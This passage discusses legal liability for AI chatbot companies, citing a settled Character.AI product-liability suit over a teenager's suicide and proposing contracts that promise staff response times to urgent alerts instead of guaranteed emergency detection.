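Families can also argue that the product was defective. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. The judge allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product-liability law, 段 and colleagues report. The case has since been settled, according to Singer and Sheehan, so it produced no verdict on how safe such a design has to be.

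Fear of liability can discourage companies from promising to detect emergencies, as it did with Naver. A contract could instead promise only what staff can control, such as opening every urgent alert within ten minutes and trying a second contact if the first doesn't answer. The company would then be liable for an alert it ignored, but not for every emergency its software failed to recognise.
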